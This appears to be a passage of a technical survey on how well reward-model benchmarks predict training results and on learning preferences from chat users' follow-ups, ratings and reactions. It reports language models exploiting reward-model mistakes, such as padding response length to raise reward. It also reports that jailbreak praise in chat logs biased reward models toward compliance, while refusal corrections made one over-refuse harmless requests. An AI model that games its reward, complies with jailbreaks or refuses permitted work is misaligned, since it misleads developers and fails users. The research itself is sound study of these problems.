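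Style control removes one possible shared bias, the preference for long and neatly formatted responses. With style-controlled Arena scores, the correlation for accuracy on user votes falls from 0.71 to 0.66, while the correlation for the five tests with checkable answers hardly changes. The gain from Athene-RM-70B shrinks from 38 points to 32. Style explains a small part of the result, but style control can't remove other tastes that the two groups of voters share.

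Frick and colleagues also point out that they tested one base model and one training method. Their DPO training was offline, meaning that Llama wrote all its responses before training began. In online methods, the model keeps writing new responses as it learns, so it has more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Best-of-16 and online training

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 against results from both best-of-N sampling and an online method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). They started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. They measured the results with standard tests rather than user votes.

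In the best-of-N test, the model generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, including MATH, IFEval and AlpacaEval, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The average quality of a reward model's selections correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. RewardBench 2 uses mostly user prompts and the seven tests use mostly authored ones, but all of them score responses largely on correctness. That similarity may matter more than the difference in prompts.

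The correlation also depends on the model that writes the responses. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference, so they kept the weaker Tülu model. A developer with a better model should expect a weaker correlation.

Training with PPO gave very different results. The team used 17 reward models and averaged each trained model's scores over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1.

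| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, with training data that included Tülu's prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped labels in the training data | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tülu model, with only Skywork's training data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

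The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good language models, although their RewardBench 2 scores differed by 19 points. The three reward models built on Llama had the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, but the language models trained with them improved by at most 2.3 points. The gap remained when the team changed the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

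So a reward model can be very good at choosing among a Tülu model's responses and still be bad at training that model. Malik and colleagues don't establish why. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from their own base model or its relatives, but that bias should also affect best-of-16 sampling. PPO may make the bias worse, because the trained model changes in response to the scores, and a reward model built on Llama may score the new responses less reliably.

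The PPE experiment doesn't show the same pattern. InternLM2-7B-Reward isn't from the Llama family, yet the copy trained with it gained 26 points, while the copy trained with Skywork's reward model, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, didn't improve. A mismatch between base models may matter less in offline training, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### When the prompts don't match

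The two reward models in the last row of the table were trained only on Skywork's preference pairs, while PPO used Tülu's prompts. The resulting language models scored 1 to 3.7 points lower than those in the first row. Three reward models in the first row were trained on both datasets and did as well as the others in that row, so the lower scores came from leaving out Tülu's data rather than from including Skywork's.

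This is weak evidence about the effect of prompts alone, because the datasets also differ in size, responses and labels. Skywork's has 80,000 pairs and Tülu's has 270,000. A clean test would be to train one reward model on user prompts and another on authored prompts, using datasets of the same size with the same kinds of responses and labels.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, isolated the prompts better, though without human judgments. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and how much a language model guided by the copy improved according to the true standard. The Spearman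 correlation between these two measures was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

They then measured accuracy and improvement separately for each kind of prompt. With best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics predicted improvement in mathematics with a correlation of 0.61, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four kinds of prompt. But accuracy on hard chat prompts predicted improvement on ordinary chat better than accuracy on ordinary chat did (0.68 against 0.53). With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics hardly predicted improvement in mathematics (0.15), possibly because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the model responds to others.

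In another test, GPT-4o rewrote some of the prompts used to measure accuracy. Accuracy predicted PPO results less well as the share of rewritten prompts increased. The correlation between accuracy and best-of-N results changed less.

For the same total number of responses, Wen and colleagues usually got better predictions by using more responses per prompt than by using more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. This supports RewardBench 2's use of four responses per prompt. Taking the responses from the language model that would later be trained did not consistently improve predictions.

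### Comparing the tests on the same reward models

An appendix to RewardBench 2 gives the 17 reward models' scores on several other tests, including RewardBench and PPE's user votes, so the three tests can be compared on the same reward models and outcomes. The table shows the Pearson correlations calculated from these scores. "Matched" means the nine reward models that use Tülu's base model and prompts.

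| Test | Best-of-16, without the flipped-label models (14) | PPO, all reward models (17) | PPO, without the flipped-label models (14) | PPO, matched only (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE's user votes | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |

Across the full set of 17 reward models, all three tests correlate strongly with PPO results, but only because they detect the three models with flipped labels, which no developer would seriously consider using. Without those three, the correlations turn negative, mostly because the mismatched reward models score well on the tests but produce poor models when used for training. Among the matched reward models, none of the tests shows a clear relationship with PPO results, but there was little difference to predict, since the trained models' scores differed by only 1.2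 points.

PPE's user votes predicted best-of-16 results better than either version of RewardBench did. This is surprising, because most of the outcome tests measure correctness rather than popularity. It is some evidence in favour of users' prompts and votes, and it doesn't depend on Arena's users also judging the outcome. But several of the 14 reward models differ only in their training settings, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent models would.

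### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy would predict training results well if a reward model's mistakes were random. Suppose its score is the true quality of a response plus random noise, both normally distributed. When someone selects responses with high scores, the share of the gain that reflects real quality is

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly and half of any gain in its score is real. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain is real. Wen and colleagues compared this relationship with their best-of-N results and found that some reward models with similar accuracy had very different effects. Picking the top response from ever larger samples hardly lowered true quality with some of them but clearly lowered it with others. Mistakes that all point in the same direction,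 such as a preference for flattery, are a likely cause, because selection accumulates them instead of averaging them out.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that online training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a language model is likely to write. They measure the spread by the variance of the scores:

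reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

If a language model is equally likely to give two responses, and a reward model scores the better one 0.51 and the worse one 0.49, the variance of the rewards is 0.0001. If a second reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16. Both reward models have perfect accuracy, but the first barely pushes the language model towards the better response. Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance, so reducing the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long.

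They confirmed the effect with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, treating the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true rewards. They made one reward model that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Despite its perfect accuracy, it improved the language model more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the model's own responses correctly. After one pass through the training data, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial reward model. Over longer training, inaccurate reward models did worse, because the language model learned to exploit their mistakes.

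This helps explain why accuracy worked better as a predictor in some experiments than in others. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. The PPE experiment also used only the order, because DPO does not take the scores as input. In PPO the sizes of the scores matter too.

The spread also depends on the language model, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's typical responses and nearly identical scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, the best reward model varied from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for all of them.

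### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much online training improves a language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used 13 reward models to train four small language models from different families. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy was measured on the same prompts used for training, so a mismatch in prompts can't explain the weak correlation. The pattern was similar with real users' prompts from a WildChat dataset.

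The paper's explanation is that some mistakes do no harm. If a reward model prefers a terrible response to a bad one but scores both below the average for the language model's responses, training makes both less likely. A mistake can even help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more likely one had 0.8, and all others had −1. With accurate rewards, the model first learned to give the mediocre response and was slow to switch to the best one. When the mediocre response wrongly received −1, the model learned to give the best one directly.

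A modified accuracy score that ignores these harmless mistakes usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation was still below 0.4. The main results again used ArmoRM as the standard of quality, though using a GPT model as judge gave similar results.

Two reward models with nearly identical test scores can also have opposite effects on the models they train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write out their reasons before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B predicted 65.2% of PPE's user votes and RRM-32B 65.1%, and on RewardBench 2 they scored 87.9 and 88.5. The researchers then used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other copy's average score collapsed even though the reward it received kept rising.

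Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' reasons for their choices. A reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. Training would then produce more bullet points but no more sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasons unsound for 62.4% of the votes RRM-32B predicted correctly and 36.9% of those Qwen3-14B predicted correctly. Gemini had also written the reference explanations, so these rates partly measure agreement with Gemini. Qwen3-14B may also have benefited from belonging to the same family as the model it trained, given what Malik and colleagues found about mismatched base models.

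*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that, for NVIDIA's models, a higher RewardBench score didn't reliably lead to a better Arena-Hard result after training, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable and the style-controlled Arena-Hard score was higher. However, a large reward model doesn't guarantee a good result, as the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model in the PPE experiment shows.

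A test designed for one specific purpose may predict better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. None of the experiments by Malik, Wen, Razin or Lai and their colleagues used human votes to decide the outcome. Their results show that accuracy often fails to predict how well online training works by automatic measures, but they don't show whether users would have noticed the same differences.

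Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to use PPO copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the reward model itself. Developers can then apply the recipe to a base model from the same family as the language model they want to train, with prompts like those they will use in PPO.

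## Reading preferences from users' follow-up messages

Developers usually get preference labels by paying raters or asking visitors to vote. Chat logs already contain some of the same information. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a packing list for a hiking weekend, receives a list of summer clothes and writes, "No, we're going in January." The chatbot writes a new list, and the user replies, "Perfect, thanks." These two messages show that the first list was bad, what was wrong with it and that the second one was better, even though nobody asked the user to rate anything. Researchers call such evidence implicit feedback.

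With implicit feedback, the prompts and the preferences come from the same people. In practice, however, a language model finds and interprets the relevant messages in logs of a million conversations, so the quality of the labels depends on both the user and the model.

### Five types of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M into five types. One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one user message and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

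| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without a correction | "You're wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

Praise is the only positive type of follow-up. It is probably rare because complaining may get the user a better answer, while giving thanks does not. Requests for clarification count as only mildly negative, since the response may have been on the right track.

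Different types of follow-up messages are useful for different kinds of training. A bare "You're wrong" marks a response as bad, while a correction also shows what a better response would contain. When a user rephrases a request, the responses to the two versions can form a preference pair if the second response is better.

### Why the counts differ

Three counts based on WildChat differ widely on how common feedback is. Peng and colleagues, who built the WildReward models, had gpt-oss-120b classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o and found far more feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in almost every message after the first.

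| Source | Who labelled the messages | Share of follow-ups with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, told to require explicit evidence | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o, shown only the user's requests | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers | 92% (165 of 179) |

Much of the gap comes from definitions. Peng and colleagues instructed their classifier to treat a follow-up question without a clear positive or negative cue as neutral. Jin and colleagues' classifier compared the new message with the user's first request and counted most revised requests as feedback. One user received 20 themes for a summer camp and asked for 20 more, adding "make them creative", which suggests that the first 20 were dull. Another asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, and then how its different social classes saw the habit. That also counted as feedback, though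 the user may have just been curious. Jin and colleagues didn't give their classifier the chatbot's responses, so it couldn't detect whether anything had been wrong with them.

The conversations Liu and colleagues read were also unusually long. Of the 34, 29 had at least four user messages, while WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns. Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In their sample, it appeared in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards, and Jin and colleagues classed 83% of messages after the fifth turn as revised requests with feedback. People still working on the same task by then have often not got what they wanted, and many satisfied users have already left.

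The share of conversations found to contain feedback differs even between studies of the same log. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic method found feedback in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision, and found feedback in about 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations.

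### How accurately models detect feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B search the conversations they had already labelled. It flagged 134 cases of feedback, of which 58 were real, a precision of 43%. Those 58 were 58% of all the real cases. Mixtral identified the type of feedback correctly in only 38 of the 58. Some of the errors were debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified the second question as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question.

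Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a better prompt with worked examples and had it label every message in their hand-labelled conversations, but this didn't solve the problem. Its precision was 61%, but it found only 36% of the feedback. It correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time, whereas always answering "feedback" would have been correct about two thirds of the time. Two of the researchers agreed with each other far better, at 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

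GPT-4 did better with Shi and colleagues' lists of signs. On the same scale, it agreed with human experts at 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Dissatisfaction makes up most of the feedback, but it is harder to recognise because users express it in more varied ways.

Noisy labels can still be useful for training if the errors are mostly random. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on responses that users had praised and tested it on prompts that people wrote for the OpenAssistant dataset. A human rater preferred the trained model's response to the untrained model's in 77% of comparisons. Most of the improvement didn't come from the praise, since the original model had no chat training and a copy trained on the same number of random conversations did almost as well. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 75% after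 training on random conversations, 78% after training on praised responses, and 79% after training on praised responses and then on complaints.

### How WildReward turns messages into scores

Peng and colleagues used the feedback to train a reward model, which can then score responses to new prompts. They built their training data from a larger release of WildChat in five steps:

1. They kept English and Chinese conversations and removed requests that needed images, web searches or outside documents, as well as very short messages and long conversations.
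2. gpt-oss-120b read each follow-up message and placed the user's satisfaction on one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. "Perfect answer" is explicit satisfaction, while "Interesting, what happens if we scale it?" is positive engagement.
3. They looked for hidden positives among the neutral messages. If a user had reacted positively within two turns and the two requests were similar in meaning, they relabelled the neutral case as positive. This added 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. They checked 20 such cases and found the assumption correct in 90%.
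4. gpt-oss-120b reviewed the complaints about refusals. Where the user had asked for something harmful and the chatbot had rightly refused, they corrected the label. There were 572 such cases.
5. They discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 examples with four levels.

Some labels may reflect the classifier's rating of the response more than the user's. Under its instructions, the classifier should judge only from the user's message, but when the message is unclear, it can also look at the response and choose a positive or negative level if the response seems good or bad. Peng and colleagues don't report how often it relied on the response.

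Each example has one response and one level, so there are no pairs for the Bradley-Terry formula to compare. WildReward instead estimates three probabilities for each response: that the user's satisfaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log(probability given to the correct answer to "is the level above k?"), for k = 1, 2, 3

The reward is the expected level:

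reward = 1 + P(level above 1) + P(level above 2) + P(level above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. Suppose the user's actual level was 3, positive engagement. The correct answers are then yes, yes and no. The model gave these answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.11 = 0.72. If the user had rejected the response, all three correct answers would be no, and the loss would be 3.32. The loss grows with the distance between the prediction and the label, although the formula does not require the levels to be evenly spaced.

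This method also makes scores comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 WildChat examples they had kept out of training. WildReward separated well-received from badly received responses much better than conventional reward models did. It had an advantage because the test labels came from the same procedure as its training labels, though two of the researchers checked the test labels by hand.

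### What WildReward gains

On tests of reward models such as RewardBench and Arena's votes, WildReward performs about as well overall as conventional models. It compares best with them when style is misleading. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional models. On the easy part it scored 83.5%, compared with 92.2% for the best conventional model. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long but wrong answers, which would teach a reward model to ignore length. WildReward may also have benefited from being built on Qwen3, which is newer than the models behind its competitors.

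Feedback from more people produced better reward models. Peng and colleagues built pairs of equal-sized training sets, one with ten times as many users as the other. The set with more users gave better results at every size. Jin and colleagues found the same with their method when they compared 1,268 users with 10. More users also bring more varied requests, so the benefit may come from the prompts as much as from the range of preferences.

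To test whether WildReward improves a language model, Peng and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO. The model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts from Infinity Instruct, a general training dataset, and learned from the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. For comparison, they repeated the training with ArmoRM in place of WildReward.

| Model | AlpacaEval (mostly authored) | Arena-Hard (users') | Average of six tests |
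|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Trained with ArmoRM | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Trained with WildReward | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

WildReward beat ArmoRM by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval and 5.8 on Arena-Hard, so its advantage didn't depend on testing with user prompts. The other four tests cover mathematics, general knowledge and following exact instructions. ArmoRM is only one competitor, and not a strong one at predicting users' votes. GPT-4o mini judged the responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and no people compared the trained models. When the model wrote all its responses before training rather than during it, WildReward raised the average by only 0.5 points.

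### Complaints about refusals and praise for jailbreaks

The 572 corrected refusals make up 0.3% of WildReward's data, but they had a large effect. Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without the corrections and tested it and the original on RM-Bench's safety questions.

| Version | Harmful requests, where refusing is right | Harmless requests, where helping is right |
|---|---|---|
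| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model learned that users dislike refusals and almost always gave the higher score to the response that complied. The corrections fixed this but also made the model wrong on more than a quarter of the harmless requests. A developer who used the corrected model for training might get a chatbot that refuses too much.

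This small number of labels could have a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of the WildChat responses they sampled. If the rate is similar in WildReward's data, the 572 corrections cover at least 30% of the refusals used to train the reward model.

Praise can mislead for a related reason. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 messages whose responses drew praise with 1,000 random messages from each log. The messages that led to praise tended to be slightly more toxic. In LMSYS-Chat-1M they were also vaguer, with an average of 18% of the seven qualities that Arena-Hard's makers look for, compared with 31% for random messages. When the researchers read the messages that led to praise, they found that many were jailbreaks, attempts to make a chatbot do something its developers have trained it to refuse. Users praised the chatbot when it complied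 and sometimes used the praise to push it further.

Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the praised responses were successful jailbreaks. In WildChat, the praised responses followed requests of slightly higher quality than average, which suggests that jailbreaks are less of a problem there. But complaints about proper refusals lower the score for refusing, and praise for successful jailbreaks raises the score for complying. Both errors bias the reward model toward compliance, so more data wouldn't cancel them out.

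### Learning from what the complaint says

A label such as "negative" leaves out most of what a user wrote. In the packing-list example, it would record that the list was bad but not that the trip was in January. In 2024, Shi and colleagues used what users wrote in their follow-up messages to build WildFeedback, a dataset of 20,281 preference pairs. GPT-4 summarised what the dissatisfied user wanted, then wrote a new response using the summary as an instruction. The researchers labelled the new response as preferred and the one the user had complained about as rejected. Since some users wanted harmful material, they also instructed GPT-4 to keep its response safe.

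Shi and colleagues trained three small models on WildFeedback and compared them with copies trained on UltraFeedback, whose prompts come from existing instruction datasets. For UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4 write both responses and choose between them, so the two training sets differed in both prompts and labels. On Arena-Hard, the WildFeedback copies led by 1.9, 0.3 and 0.3 points. On AlpacaEval, two led by about 2 points and one trailed by 1.2. The differences are small, and WildFeedback's advantage was no larger on Arena-Hard's user prompts than on AlpacaEval's authored ones.

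The largest advantage was on 540 WildFeedback prompts from users who weren't in the training data. GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 copy trained on WildFeedback 45.5% of the time and the one trained on UltraFeedback 38.8% of the time. When GPT-4 was told what the original user had wanted, it preferred the WildFeedback copy 50.8% of the time. Without that information, it often failed to prefer responses that suited the user.

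Liu and colleagues tested the value of the content more directly. They had GPT-4o mini answer requests again when the first response had drawn a complaint. It answered once after seeing only the original request, and once after also seeing the first response and the complaint. They then trained Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B to imitate the new answers, using up to 20,000 conversations from one log at a time. The table shows the average of five training runs.

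| Log and model | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, whose questions researchers wrote, and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which uses prompts from users, it hurt in every comparison, by 4 to 20 points. Both tests used the same trained models and the same instructions for GPT-4 as judge, so the reversal must come from the prompts. Who wrote them may not be the cause, because WildBench's prompts are also harder and more than five times as long.

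Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's users state clearly what they want, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request. In the packing list example, the new answer would list winter clothes, but the model being trained is given only the original request, which didn't mention January. It could therefore learn to list winter clothes whenever someone asks about hiking.

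Choosing prompts that had drawn complaints didn't reliably help either. With the complaint hidden, these prompts gave better MT-Bench results than random ones for Vicuna but worse results for Mistral, and on WildBench random prompts were at least as good in all four cases. Liu and colleagues also repeated the earlier approach of training only on whether feedback was positive or negative. This training improved Mistral in most cases but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

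### Adding the user's history

If a complaint reflects one person's taste, a model could learn it as that person's preference instead of everyone's. Jin and colleagues do this in reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model reads a user's earlier conversations and writes a profile of up to five preferences, such as liking statistics and concrete evidence. The model being trained receives this profile with the prompt.

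RLHI has two versions. In the first, the model rewrites a response that a user complained about, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. The second version also works for requests without feedback. The model writes 64 responses, a reward model scores them based on the user's profile, and training uses the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and replaced ChatGPT's responses in WildChat with Llama's own. Users had complained about ChatGPT's responses, so some complaints may not fit Llama's. The main test used held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 read a profile of each user and chose between the trained model's response and ChatGPT's original. The table also shows two control methods, one that rewrote responses without seeing the complaint and one that scored them without the profile.

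| Method | Held-out WildChat users | Arena-Hard (users') | AlpacaEval (mostly authored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5 | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites, complaint hidden | 46.3 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites, complaint shown | 52.0 | 51.2 | 35.2 |
| Rewards without the profile | 47.9 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| Rewards with the profile | 51.3 | 64.3 | 77.9 |

Showing the complaint added 5.7 points on the held-out users, but only about 1 point on Arena-Hard and half a point on AlpacaEval. The profile made a similar difference. Feedback therefore helped mainly when the judge had information about whose feedback it was. Both Arena-Hard and the main test use user prompts, so whether the label reflects the individual user seems to matter more here than the prompt's source.

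In a separate test, ten people compared responses to 50 messages each and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. These people stood in for the WildChat users. They didn't compare RLHI with the control methods, so their choices don't show how much the complaints or profiles contributed.

The method also relies heavily on a conventional reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Jin and colleagues used it to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original response, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on the held-out users and 17.7 on the standard benchmarks with this filtering, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The method evidently needs a model trained on other preference data to remove much of the noise in users' complaints.

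No suitable log existed for mathematics, so they simulated one. A program took 10,000 wrong solutions and added comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Both the prompts and the feedback were artificial. The experiment also had no control that hid the comments, so the result doesn't show that the comments caused the gain.

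### Training on follow-ups without labelling them

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid classifying feedback altogether. Their method calculates how likely the model finds each word of a logged response, first from the conversation alone and then with the user's next message added as a hint. The training signal for each word is

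signal = log(probability with the hint / probability without it)

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. When the model is given the objection, it assigns a lower probability to the words after "YES". If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the signal is log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.7, and training makes the word more likely. A follow-up on an unrelated subject should hardly change the probabilities, so the method needs no separate step to filter out such messages.

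They trained four models on 14,000 of the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected. The table shows each score before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval (mostly authored) | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts (users') | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing (users') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
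| Olmo 3 7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

All four models improved on AlpacaEval, but results on user prompts were mixed. Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval's authored prompts and lost 1.2 on the hard user prompts in Arena-Hard. Changes of about a point on Arena-Hard mean little, since Yorke found that repeated runs of the same judge differ by as much. Still, the pattern resembles what Liu and colleagues found on MT-Bench and WildBench, where learning from follow-ups helped more reliably on short authored prompts than on hard user prompts.

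### Whether judges notice the corrections

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied to Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints do help models fix their responses and that judge models often fail to detect this. They took o3's answers to the 500 hard prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0 and had a model plant an error in each, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user, not just inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers, with and without a comment explaining the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from chat logs.

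In the last column, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, should have preferred it every time. Ties count as mistakes.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
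| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge did worst on problems that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the two Gemini models having similar abilities, so that a problem one misses when revising is often one the other misses when judging. Revisions made without feedback also contained more style changes, which the judge may have favored.

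The evidence from planted errors is good, because human and automatic checks of whether an error had been fixed agreed closely (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the real complaints, agreement was only 0.24, so the 34% and 54% may partly reflect mistakes about which version was fixed. People found it too hard to compare the long responses directly, so there are no human preferences to compare with the judge's.

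This could explain part of the poor WildBench results, since GPT-4 may have missed improvements in long answers to difficult requests. It doesn't explain why the same judge favored models trained on complaints in most of the MT-Bench comparisons, unless corrections are easier to see in short answers. The 2026 experiments also tested only revision, where the model is given the complaint, while Liu and colleagues tested whether a trained model gives better answers to new prompts.

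Before using the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove those that applied only to one person. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but models shouldn't learn from it to make every pasta recipe vegan. The filter kept 47.9% of the complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the model's decisions in a sample. Liu and colleagues hadn't applied such a filter, so their models probably learned to apply many individual users' wishes to everyone.

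## Learning from ratings, reactions and clicks

Button presses are simpler to train on than follow-up messages, which a language model must first interpret and often gets wrong. Many chatbots let users mark a response with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or an emoji, and code editors can record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. These labels come from the person who needed the answer. They cost almost nothing to collect, and users supply far more of them than paid raters could.

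However, most people don't press a feedback button, and those who do usually rate a single response. Without their opinion of another response to the same prompt, there is no preference pair to train on.

### Turning a heart into a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. About 0.1% of responses receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to return. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts.

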